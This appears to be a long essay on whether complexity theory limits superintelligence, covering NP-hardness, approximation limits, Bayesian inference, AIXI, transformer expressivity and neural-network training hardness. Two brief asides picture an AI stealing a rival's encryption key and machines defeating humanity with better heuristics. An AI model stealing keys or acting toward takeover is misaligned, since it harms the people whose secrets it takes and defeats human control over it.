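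We can prove that a tour is close to the shortest without knowing the shortest. We give every pair of cities a number, 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if it doesn't. For each city, the numbers of the pairs that include it add up to 2, because the tour arrives once and leaves once. We then allow fractions between 0 and 1, and look for the numbers that obey this rule and give the smallest total distance, counting each pair's distance multiplied by its number. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Every real tour obeys the rule, so no tour can be shorter than this minimum.

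The answer usually contains fractions or several separate loops. The software then adds more rules that every real tour obeys but the current answer breaks, which raises the minimum. If the minimum reaches the length of a known tour, that tour is the shortest. If it stops just below, as it did for the world tour, no tour can be shorter than the known one by more than the difference.

### Random choices

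In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a simple randomized algorithm for 3-SAT. It starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its three variables at random. If it hasn't succeeded after 3n flips, where n is the number of variables, it starts again from a new random assignment. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the current assignment must differ from it on at least one variable in the false clause, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of getting closer to it.

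Schöning proved that roughly (4/3)^n starts are enough to find a satisfying assignment with high probability. For n = 100, that is about 3 × 10^12 starts of up to 300 flips each. If each flip takes a thousand steps, a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would finish in about one second. Trying every assignment would take 40,000 years.

The algorithm has a small risk of error, because if it finds no satisfying assignment, the formula is only probably unsatisfiable. Running it from more starting points makes a mistake as unlikely as one wants, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a mistake soon becomes less likely than a hardware glitch.

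The running time is still exponential, though, and most theorists expect that random choices never turn a super-polynomial problem into a polynomial one. One of OpenAI's October proofs, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*, establishes the matching claim for programs with very little memory, showing that random choices don't let them solve anything they couldn't solve otherwise.

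### Changing the problem

Engineers can sometimes avoid a hard problem by changing the system that produces it. A chip with 1,000 memory cells has up to 2^1000 internal states, and it can be very difficult to find inputs that put it into the state that would reveal a manufacturing fault. Chip makers therefore add wiring that links the cells in a chain during testing, which lets the tester load any state in 1,000 clock cycles.

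*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse robot, which can manage with worse vision than a human worker if the owner puts lines or barcodes on the floor. An AI with a lot of control over its surroundings would have many such ways to make a problem easier. It would have fewer against an opponent who chooses the problem, such as a rival who encrypts messages, though it could try to steal the key instead of breaking the encryption.

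### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Ramez Naam, a writer and technologist quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argued that an AI could not rapidly make itself superintelligent because real problems get harder so quickly. He included some important cases of protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems.

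In a common simplified model of protein folding, the protein is a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some of the beads repel water, and the best fold puts as many of those as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard.

In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 nevertheless scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test of predicting protein shapes. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. This success is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible string of beads, because the test consisted mostly of proteins from living things.

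If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Many small proteins fold in under a second, which is too quickly to pass through every shape. A chain that encoded a hard instance of the folding problem would get stuck in a shape that isn't the best, or end up in different shapes at different times. It would usually be useless or even harmful to the cell, so natural selection tends to remove such chains. In most of the chains that survive, small local movements lead to the same shape nearly every time.

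Evolution also leaves clues about a protein's shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. Comparing related proteins from many species can therefore show which parts touch. AlphaFold learned to use such patterns from well over 100,000 shapes measured in laboratories, so it didn't need to search for the lowest-energy fold. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and a single predicted shape is of little use for proteins without a fixed shape.

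Designing a protein can be easier than predicting the shape of an arbitrary one, because the designer can discard any sequence whose shape is hard to predict. The same is true of much of engineering, where a superintelligence could choose designs it can analyse.

### Is mathematics inherently hard for AI?

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue from complexity theory that settling open mathematical questions will remain hard for computers, and that AI won't make proofs substantially easier to find. They assume that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that the complexity of deciding whether a given statement follows from given axioms accurately measures how hard proofs are to find. They add that this general decision problem has very high complexity, and that no computer we could build and use could decide arbitrary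 instances of it.

The claim about high complexity is a theorem. For axioms strong enough to cover ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it follows from them. An algorithm does exist for arithmetic with only addition, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c > 0.

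Dean and Naibo then looked at problems that computers had already solved. One was whether you can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 a SAT solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, and the proof was more than 200 terabytes long.

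They regard this as brute force, since the computer generates candidates and tests them. They point out that it suits only statements of a simple logical form, which are true because some finite object exists that a search can find. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is however equivalent to saying that every whole number has a certain property, and checking numbers one at a time can never prove that. They write that an automated solution to a problem of this rank, if it ever comes, "may still be a long way off".

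In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

This is evidence against the premise that the general problem accurately measures the difficulty of finding the proofs people want, though the theorems still hold and no algorithm decides every mathematical statement. Dean and Naibo had already written that the questions mathematicians choose might be easier than arbitrary ones, and that an automated solution to a longstanding open problem would be highly relevant to their argument. Perhaps mathematicians select questions somewhat as evolution selects proteins, because they favour questions that connect to things they already understand.

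The models must have had very good ways of choosing what to try, not just more brute force. Even if each line of the proof offered just two choices, there would be 2^17,400,000 candidates, and no computer could test a noticeable share of them. Dean and Naibo already found it puzzling that the earlier, much smaller searches succeeded after covering only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

Their argument is stronger if the goal is human understanding. Aaronson expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. That limits what mathematicians get from AI, but it wouldn't stop an AI from using a theorem it had proved. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October, but a list of successes doesn't show what share of attempts failed, so we shouldn't conclude that AI can now settle any question.

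### Where approximation stops

For some problems, even finding a rough answer is NP-hard. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a round trip through n towns can visit each town once using only certain roads. We can turn this into a search for the cheapest tour by setting the price of travel at 1 on each of those roads and at a million times n on every other connection. If the trip exists, the cheapest tour costs n. If it doesn't, every tour costs more than a million times n. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the cheapest tour would therefore answer the original question. This argument doesn't apply to the world tour, because on a map going directly is never longer than going through a third city.

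Creating such a gap is harder for other problems. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, creates one by translating any formula into a set of constraints where either some assignment meets all of them or every assignment misses at least a fixed fraction. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) notes that, as a consequence, getting within some fixed factor of the best answer is NP-hard for problems about satisfying many constraints at once.

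In 3-SAT, for example, a random assignment makes a clause with three different variables false one time in eight, so on average it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. If P ≠ NP, a superintelligence limited to polynomial time can't make that guarantee either.

The exact limit for Max-Cut was unknown until this autumn. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three links. Choosing each point's group by coin toss cuts half the links on average.

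In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It replaces each point with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions and gives each link the value (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its ends. This value ranges from 0 for identical arrows to 1 for opposite ones. A cut is the special case in which the arrows use only two opposite directions, so the best arrangement of arrows has a total value at least as high as the best cut. A computer can find that arrangement to any desired precision in polynomial time.

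The method then slices the space at random through its centre and groups the arrows by side. The slice separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/π. The ratio of this probability to the link's value is lowest at an angle of about 134 degrees, where it is 0.8786. On average, the method therefore cuts at least about 87.86% as many links as the best split. In the triangle, the arrows point 120 degrees apart and the slice always cuts two links, which is the best possible.

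Until October, theorists could prove only that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). A better algorithm might have existed anywhere between 0.8786 and 0.941. However, theorists had shown in 2007 that 0.8786 is the exact limit if the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

Subhash Khot proposed that conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. Max-Cut is the case with two values, left and right, where every constraint requires opposite values. If some assignment meets all the constraints, it is easy to find by trying each value of one variable and following the constraints from there. But if even 1% of the constraints have to fail, this method can produce an assignment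 that breaks many more. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment meets 99% of the constraints from games in which none meets more than 1%, and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the Unique Games Conjecture as one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture was among the results released on 6 October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a separate proof, which doesn't rely on unique games, that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio by any fixed amount is NP-hard.

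For Max-Cut, this limit would be tolerable for a superintelligence, because even with unlimited computing time it could cut at most about 14% more links than the 1995 method does on average. The limit also concerns only the worst case. *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* mentions work from 2026 showing that algorithms can beat 0.8786 on networks that contain a large group of points with no links between them.

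Approximation works less well when the goal is to minimize mistakes. Suppose a network has 1,000 links and the best split cuts 990 of them. A split that cuts 900 is within 10% of the best, but it leaves 100 links uncut instead of 10. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, getting within any fixed factor of the smallest number of uncut links is NP-hard. An AI that needed a large plan with very few failures couldn't rely on a general approximation algorithm to find one.

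### Problems that are hard on average

A problem that is hard on most inputs would be a more serious obstacle. Theorists call this average-case hardness and define it for a particular way of choosing inputs at random. NP-hardness doesn't imply it. Russell Impagliazzo used the name Heuristica for a possible world in which P ≠ NP but problems in NP are easy on average, and nobody has proved that ours is not such a world.

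Random 3-SAT formulas are a well-studied example. Each clause contains three variables picked at random, and each variable is negated with probability one half. Nearly every formula has a satisfying assignment when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none do when there are many. For large formulas the switch happens abruptly, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers have the most trouble near that density. Specialised methods can still satisfy formulas with a million variables at somewhat lower densities, but proving that a formula close to the threshold is unsatisfiable can be impractical with only several hundred variables.

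Part of the reason is known. As Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues explain, a clause-learning solver that finds a formula unsatisfiable has in effect built a proof using only the resolution rule, which combines "X or P" and "Y or not P" into "X or Y". In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas whose fixed number of clauses per variable is above the threshold almost always need resolution proofs of exponential length. Even a superintelligence couldn't avoid that by tuning clause learning better.

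A different kind of reasoning might avoid this difficulty. Counting shows immediately that 11 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 10 holes. But when the claim that they can is written as a logical formula, refuting it by resolution takes a proof that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. An AI could therefore gain more from a new way of reasoning than from a faster solver. It is hard to think of a practical reason to solve large random formulas, though.

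Ciphers are more important, because their designers make typical instances hard. They rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo. Suppose someone picks a random input x of length n and publishes f(x). The function f is one-way if a computer can calculate it in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices, has at most a tiny chance of finding an input that gives the same output. "Tiny" means that, as n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/n^k for every fixed k.

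The usual candidate for a one-way function is multiplying two large random primes. A computer can multiply two 500-digit primes in a fraction of a millisecond, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time, though a large enough quantum computer could. Someone who chooses the primes first can therefore produce any number of hard problems while knowing the solution to each.

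A cipher based on an NP-hard problem can still be insecure. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one in 1978, and Adi Shamir was able to break it a few years later because its keys were a special, easy case of the problem.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP isn't known to guarantee that they exist. There are none in Heuristica, the hypothetical world where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average. The encryption protecting a rival's messages from a superintelligence relies on one-way functions, so its security has weaker theoretical support than P ≠ NP. In practice, breaking it could still be much harder than solving an NP-hard delivery scheduling problem.

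## Whether thinking itself takes more than polynomial time

Phil Goetz, whose message Särelä answered in 2005, claimed that the computation needed for reasoning grows exponentially with the number of things reasoned about. He was probably right about ideal reasoning, which always draws the right conclusion from the evidence and picks the best action. But people manage without ideal reasoning, and a superintelligence might too.

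### Ideal inference

The usual ideal for reasoning from uncertain evidence is Bayesian inference, which starts with probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down the starting probabilities. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, such as from a disease to its symptoms. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables from the observed values of others.

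Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. For the four-clause formula from the first section, the network has a fair coin toss for each of A, B, C and D. It also has a variable for each clause, which is true when the coins satisfy that clause, and a final variable that is true when all the clauses are. Nine of the sixteen assignments satisfy the formula, so the final variable is true with probability 9/16. For an unsatisfiable formula, the probability would be 0. A method that could always calculate such probabilities would therefore solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions.

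Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer is NP-hard too. We can see why by adding a fifth coin, S, and supposing we learn that either S is true and the formula is satisfied, or S is false and A, B, C and D are all true. The first can happen in nine ways and the second in one, so S is true with probability 9/10. The probability would be 0 if the formula had no satisfying assignment and at least 1/2 if it had any. An estimate within 0.2 of the right answer is therefore enough to tell whether a formula can be satisfied, however many variables it has.

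The trick depends on variables that are completely determined by others. Dagum and Luby later found a randomized polynomial-time method for networks without such extreme probabilities. It works if changing a variable's influences never multiplies the probability of any of its values by more than a polynomial in the network's size. Much everyday evidence is noisy enough for this, but everyday knowledge also includes rules with almost no exceptions, such as that nobody is in two places at once.

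### Ideal planning

Choosing actions can be harder still. In a Markov decision process, an agent sees the state of the world, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. We can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion operations. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, but a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states.

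If the agent sees only clues about the state, its best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible histories after 100 steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) note in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this version of the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The problems solvable with that much memory include all of NP. If the plan has no end date, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

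They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best joint plan for two or more agents that share a goal but each see only their own clues, such as two robots pushing a box. The proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. Copies of an AI that instantly shared everything they saw would avoid this extra difficulty, because they could plan as one agent.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that doesn't know the rules of its world. As *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes, AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. It considers the programs that fit what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

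*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no computer can run AIXI. If a program could compute AIXI's predictions, a computable world could run the same program and then do something other than what it predicted. But AIXI is supposed to learn to predict every computable world, so no such program can exist.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps and uses the best output, which takes about 2^l × t steps for each action. If l is 100, about the number of bits needed to store a 12-letter word, there are more than 10^30 programs to run. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* also includes a one-off search for proofs about the programs, which takes time exponential in the length of the proofs.

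Almost all of that work goes into choosing a program, and the chosen program takes at most t steps. The factor 2^l therefore comes from searching for a good program again before every action. It doesn't show that a good program needs a lot of computation to run once somebody has found it.

### What a brain can afford

Human brains show that thinking at the human level takes a limited amount of computation. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites an estimate that the brain can perform 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, from a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Such estimates come from counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of small parts of the brain, and comparing speech recognition software with the part of the brain that processes sound.

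At 10^16 operations a second, the top of Hutter's range, a brain performs about 10^25 operations in thirty years, enough to try every assignment of a formula with about 83 variables. If this estimate of the brain's speed is a million times too low, the limit rises to about 103 variables. So human thinking can't require exact solutions to large, hard problems, and a machine that thought equally well wouldn't need them either. A supercomputer that does 10^18 operations a second is already a hundred times faster than the top of Hutter's range.

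However, this argument is about a brain of one size, so it can't show how the computation required grows. Goetz could accept the whole argument and still say that thinking slightly better than a human takes ten times as much computation.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Some cognitive scientists have proposed that minds can compute only those functions that a computer could calculate with realistic resources, because minds are physical systems with limited time and space. *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) considers this thesis. In its most common form, "realistic" means polynomial time. On this view, a theory that says people always find the most probable explanation of what they see must be wrong or incomplete if finding that explanation is NP-hard, because people often answer within seconds.

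The polynomial version seems too strict. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^k × n steps, where n is the size of the whole input and k is the size of one part of it. The time is exponential in k, but if n is a million and k is 10, the algorithm takes about a billion steps, which is manageable. Van Rooij therefore argued in 2008 for a version that allows the time to grow super-polynomially in some part of the input but not in its overall size, as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) explains. For example, inferring someone's goals from their actions is hard if many goals might be influencing them at once, but tractable if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest.

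The evidence from psychology is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases where the polynomial version fails and van Rooij's version holds, but also a case of social reasoning where the tasks people find difficult don't match those that complexity theory classes as hard.

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford objected that intractability is no problem for theories of rational thought, because people only need to behave as if they did the ideal calculation, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues reply that some process still has to produce the behaviour. Evolution can't have stored all the answers in advance, because people understand sentences that nobody has said before. Approximating the ideal answer is often NP-hard too,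 as Dagum and Luby showed for probabilities.

That leaves heuristics, methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, point out that a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem must be wrong in infinitely many cases unless P = NP. If it were wrong in only finitely many, we could store the right answers to those cases in a table and check the table first, which would give us a polynomial-time algorithm that is always right.

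They conclude that a theory should describe what the heuristic computes, not the ideal it falls short of. Van Rooij and her co-authors later suggested limiting the theory to the inputs that people normally meet, much as a theory of how birds fly doesn't have to cover every storm. The choice of theory matters to psychologists, who want to explain what people do. It matters much less to someone building an AI, who can use a heuristic without a theory of which function it computes. Both sides already accept that the brain runs a tractable procedure that usually works.

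*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) raises an objection that matters more for AI. It argues that several popular accounts of how the mind avoids intractable problems only move the difficulty to evolution. One such account says the mind has a toolbox of simple rules suited to its surroundings, but evolution still had to find those rules. If the paper is right, good thinking could take little computation but be very hard to discover.

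### What today's AI systems compute

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one new token at a time. The text passes through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and compares it with the tokens before it. The amount of computation for each new token therefore depends on the size of the model and the length of the text so far, but not on how hard the question is. To do more computation on a hard question, the model has to write more tokens before it answers. Researchers call these extra tokens a chain of thought.

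*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer takes at most about t² + n² steps to read n tokens and write t more, ignoring logarithmic factors. A chain of thought of polynomial length therefore takes polynomial time. The Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis wrote 14 million tokens. If each token took a trillion operations, the total was 1.4 × 10^19, which a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would finish in 14 seconds. If each took a thousand times more, the same machine would need less than four hours.

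Without a chain of thought, a transformer can't do much step-by-step reasoning. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that such a transformer can decide only problems in the class TC0, under the usual assumption that its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve using "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

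Suppose 2,000 cards form two sequences of 1,000, and each card names the next one in its sequence. The task is to find the last card in the same sequence as a given card. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, if a standard conjecture about TC0 is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length without a chain of thought. With one, a transformer can write down each card in turn until it reaches the last, as a person would. The conjecture may be hard to prove, since Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August that it was still unknown whether TC0 equals P.

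Experiments show the same weakness. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on combining a series of shuffles of five objects. Without a chain of thought, the transformers were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

The table shows how a transformer's computational power grows with the length of its chain of thought, according to results from Merrill and Sabharwal and from Kolaitis and Sengupta.

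| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can decide |

In the proofs for long chains, each token records one step of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The token contains the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol now under the machine, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, looks up the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then.

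Unless P = NP, no transformer can solve every 3-SAT formula with a polynomial-length chain of thought. But a transformer can in principle carry out any polynomial-time algorithm.

The 2023 proof uses an idealised transformer. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves similar results for a more realistic one whose number of layers grows slowly with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also studied models that sometimes summarise their work and continue from the summary alone. Such a model needs to keep only enough text in view to hold the computation's memory, even if the computation runs for far longer.

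They then trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying a digit, following the consequences and going back after a contradiction. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text got too long. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a transformer may be unable to learn something it could express with the right settings.

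Sudoku also illustrates what these theorems leave open. On larger grids it is NP-complete, and solving it by trying digits can take exponentially many steps. Each token still takes little compute, but the model may have to write exponentially many. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) similarly distinguishes running a generative model, which isn't a combinatorial problem, from adding a search through possible solutions, which can create one.

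We can therefore restate Goetz's claim in terms of the chain's length: perhaps each slightly deeper thought takes twice as many tokens. This is probably true for some puzzles, but the proof of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis is evidence against it in mathematics, because such a search could not have found a proof anywhere near that long.

### How far above the human level

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average performance over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, so no agent can be more intelligent in this sense, however much computing power it has.

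Hutter compares this with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player could soon learn to play perfectly, and a faster computer couldn't make it any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, looking ahead to the end of every possible game, but this takes far too much computation, so chess players can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. He expects the same of intelligence in the real world, since no computer can run AIXI.

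A maximum is only a serious limit if people are already close to it. Hutter doubted that they are, but couldn't rule it out. He also suggested that a tiny difference in score might decide which of two very advanced agents wins, as a split second can decide a race, though he admitted the analogy was weak.

In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson compares machines with people instead of with a perfect agent. He writes that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity. They would only need heuristics that, though imperfect, are better than the ones people got from a billion years of evolution.

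If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem has no best polynomial-time heuristic. Every such heuristic fails on infinitely many inputs, so we can always improve it by adding a table of the right answers to a few of them. This is compatible with Hutter's maximum, because infinitely many improvements can have a finite total, as in 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. But the table argument guarantees only trivial improvements, and nobody has proved how much larger improvements can be.

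Chess suggests that a machine can far surpass people without solving a problem perfectly. When the game is generalized to boards of any size, perfect play provably takes exponential time, yet programs on ordinary computers easily beat the best human players at standard chess. These programs look ahead selectively and judge positions better than people can. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence about skills such as judging which research is worth doing.

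### Thinking faster and thinking better

A machine could also outthink people just by being faster. Hutter distinguishes this from being more intelligent, noting that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. If an agent and its world speed up equally, nothing changes for the agent. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but at some point it has little left to learn from what it has already seen.

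Speed can still improve the quality of thinking, because many AI methods give better answers the longer they run. A chess program, for example, usually plays better when it looks further ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes an imaginary ant that, given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, could perhaps understand human civilisation. No real ant has that much time, so in practice a large enough difference in speed can determine what a mind can understand.

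For hard problems, though, a better method can help much more than a faster machine. If a machine is limited to 10^16 steps, a thousandfold speed-up lets exhaustive search handle 3-SAT formulas with ten more variables, while switching to Schöning's algorithm adds about 30.

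## Whether building a superintelligence is an intractable problem

A program can take little computation to run and still be hard to find. Entering a safe's six-digit combination takes seconds, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million. The brain shows that human thinking takes a limited amount of computation, but it doesn't show that engineers can find a program that does the same. If finding one took super-polynomial time, a superintelligence might never exist, even if running it would take little computation.

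### Training a network with three nodes

Engineers build a modern AI by choosing a neural network and training it, rather than writing its thinking procedure themselves. Training means adjusting numbers called weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) showed that finding a perfect fit can be hard even for a tiny network.

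One simple neural network has n inputs, two hidden nodes that read them, and an output node that reads the hidden nodes. Each node multiplies what it reads by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 inputs, running the network takes about 2,000 multiplications. But deciding whether any weights and thresholds for this network fit all the training examples is NP-complete.

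The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, that of dividing people into two teams so that no committee has all its members on one team. Each person is assigned one of the network's inputs. The examples require the network to output 1 when every input is off, 0 when only one person's input is on, and 1 when the inputs of exactly one committee's members are on. A few extra examples force the output node to give 1 only when both hidden nodes do.

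Suppose some weights fit all of these examples. When only one person's input is on, at least one hidden node outputs 0, and we put the person on that node's team. If a whole committee were on one team, turning on any one member's input would lower that node's total below its threshold. Turning on all of their inputs would lower it at least as far, so the network would output 0 for the committee instead of 1. Weights that fit therefore give a valid division into teams, and a valid division also gives weights that fit.

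Today's networks often use a different node, the ReLU, which outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise, but training them is still hard. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that even for a single ReLU, getting close to the smallest possible error is NP-hard. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training a two-layer network is NP-hard even if each example has only two inputs. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that the general problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which theorists believe is harder than anything in NP. Finding the fewest hidden nodes that will do a given job is also NP-hard, according to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026).

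### Why gradient descent works anyway

Engineers nevertheless train networks with up to trillions of weights using gradient descent. This method starts from random weights and measures the network's error on some examples. It calculates whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the error, moves every weight a little in the better direction, and repeats with other examples.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A machine doing 10^18 operations a second would need almost four years, and fifty such machines would need about a month. That is a lot of computation, but it grows in proportion to the number of weights and the amount of text, not exponentially.

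None of this contradicts the theorems, because gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best weights. A perfect fit to the training text would include errors in the text, and a company training a language model only needs it to do well on new text.

Engineers can also use a bigger network, since the team problem is hard to encode in weights because there are only two hidden nodes. If we allow one hidden node for every example that should give 1, we can set the weights by hand so that each node recognises one of those examples and the output node gives 1 whenever any hidden node does. Such a network has only memorised its examples. Large networks trained by gradient descent usually do much better on new examples, and theorists can only partly explain why.

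The NP-hardness of perfect training is weak evidence about whether we can build a superintelligence. A useful impossibility result would have to show that finding even a mediocre fit is intractable.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that finding a program that behaves like a human is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and can draw as many error-free samples as time allows. Each sample consists of a situation and something a person did in it. The program must fit within a given amount of memory. The result holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the program.

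The standard for success is very low. If describing a situation takes n bits, the program has to do better than random choice at picking a behaviour that a human might show. The margin only has to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000, d = 2 and half of all behaviours acceptable, being right 50.0001% of the time would be enough. The method doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is non-negligible in the same sense.

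Van Rooij and her co-authors call this problem AI-by-Learning, and the Ingenia theorem states that it is intractable. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We get samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. We are promised that either some efficient program of at most a given size gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.

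A cipher shows why Perfect-vs-Chance might be hard. Suppose each label is one bit of an encrypted version of its string. A short program containing the key gets every label right, but the labels look random to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions similar to P ≠ NP, Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

Suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on fresh samples. After repeating this enough times, we would answer "perfect" if the best program beat chance and "chance" if none did. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist if the assumptions hold.

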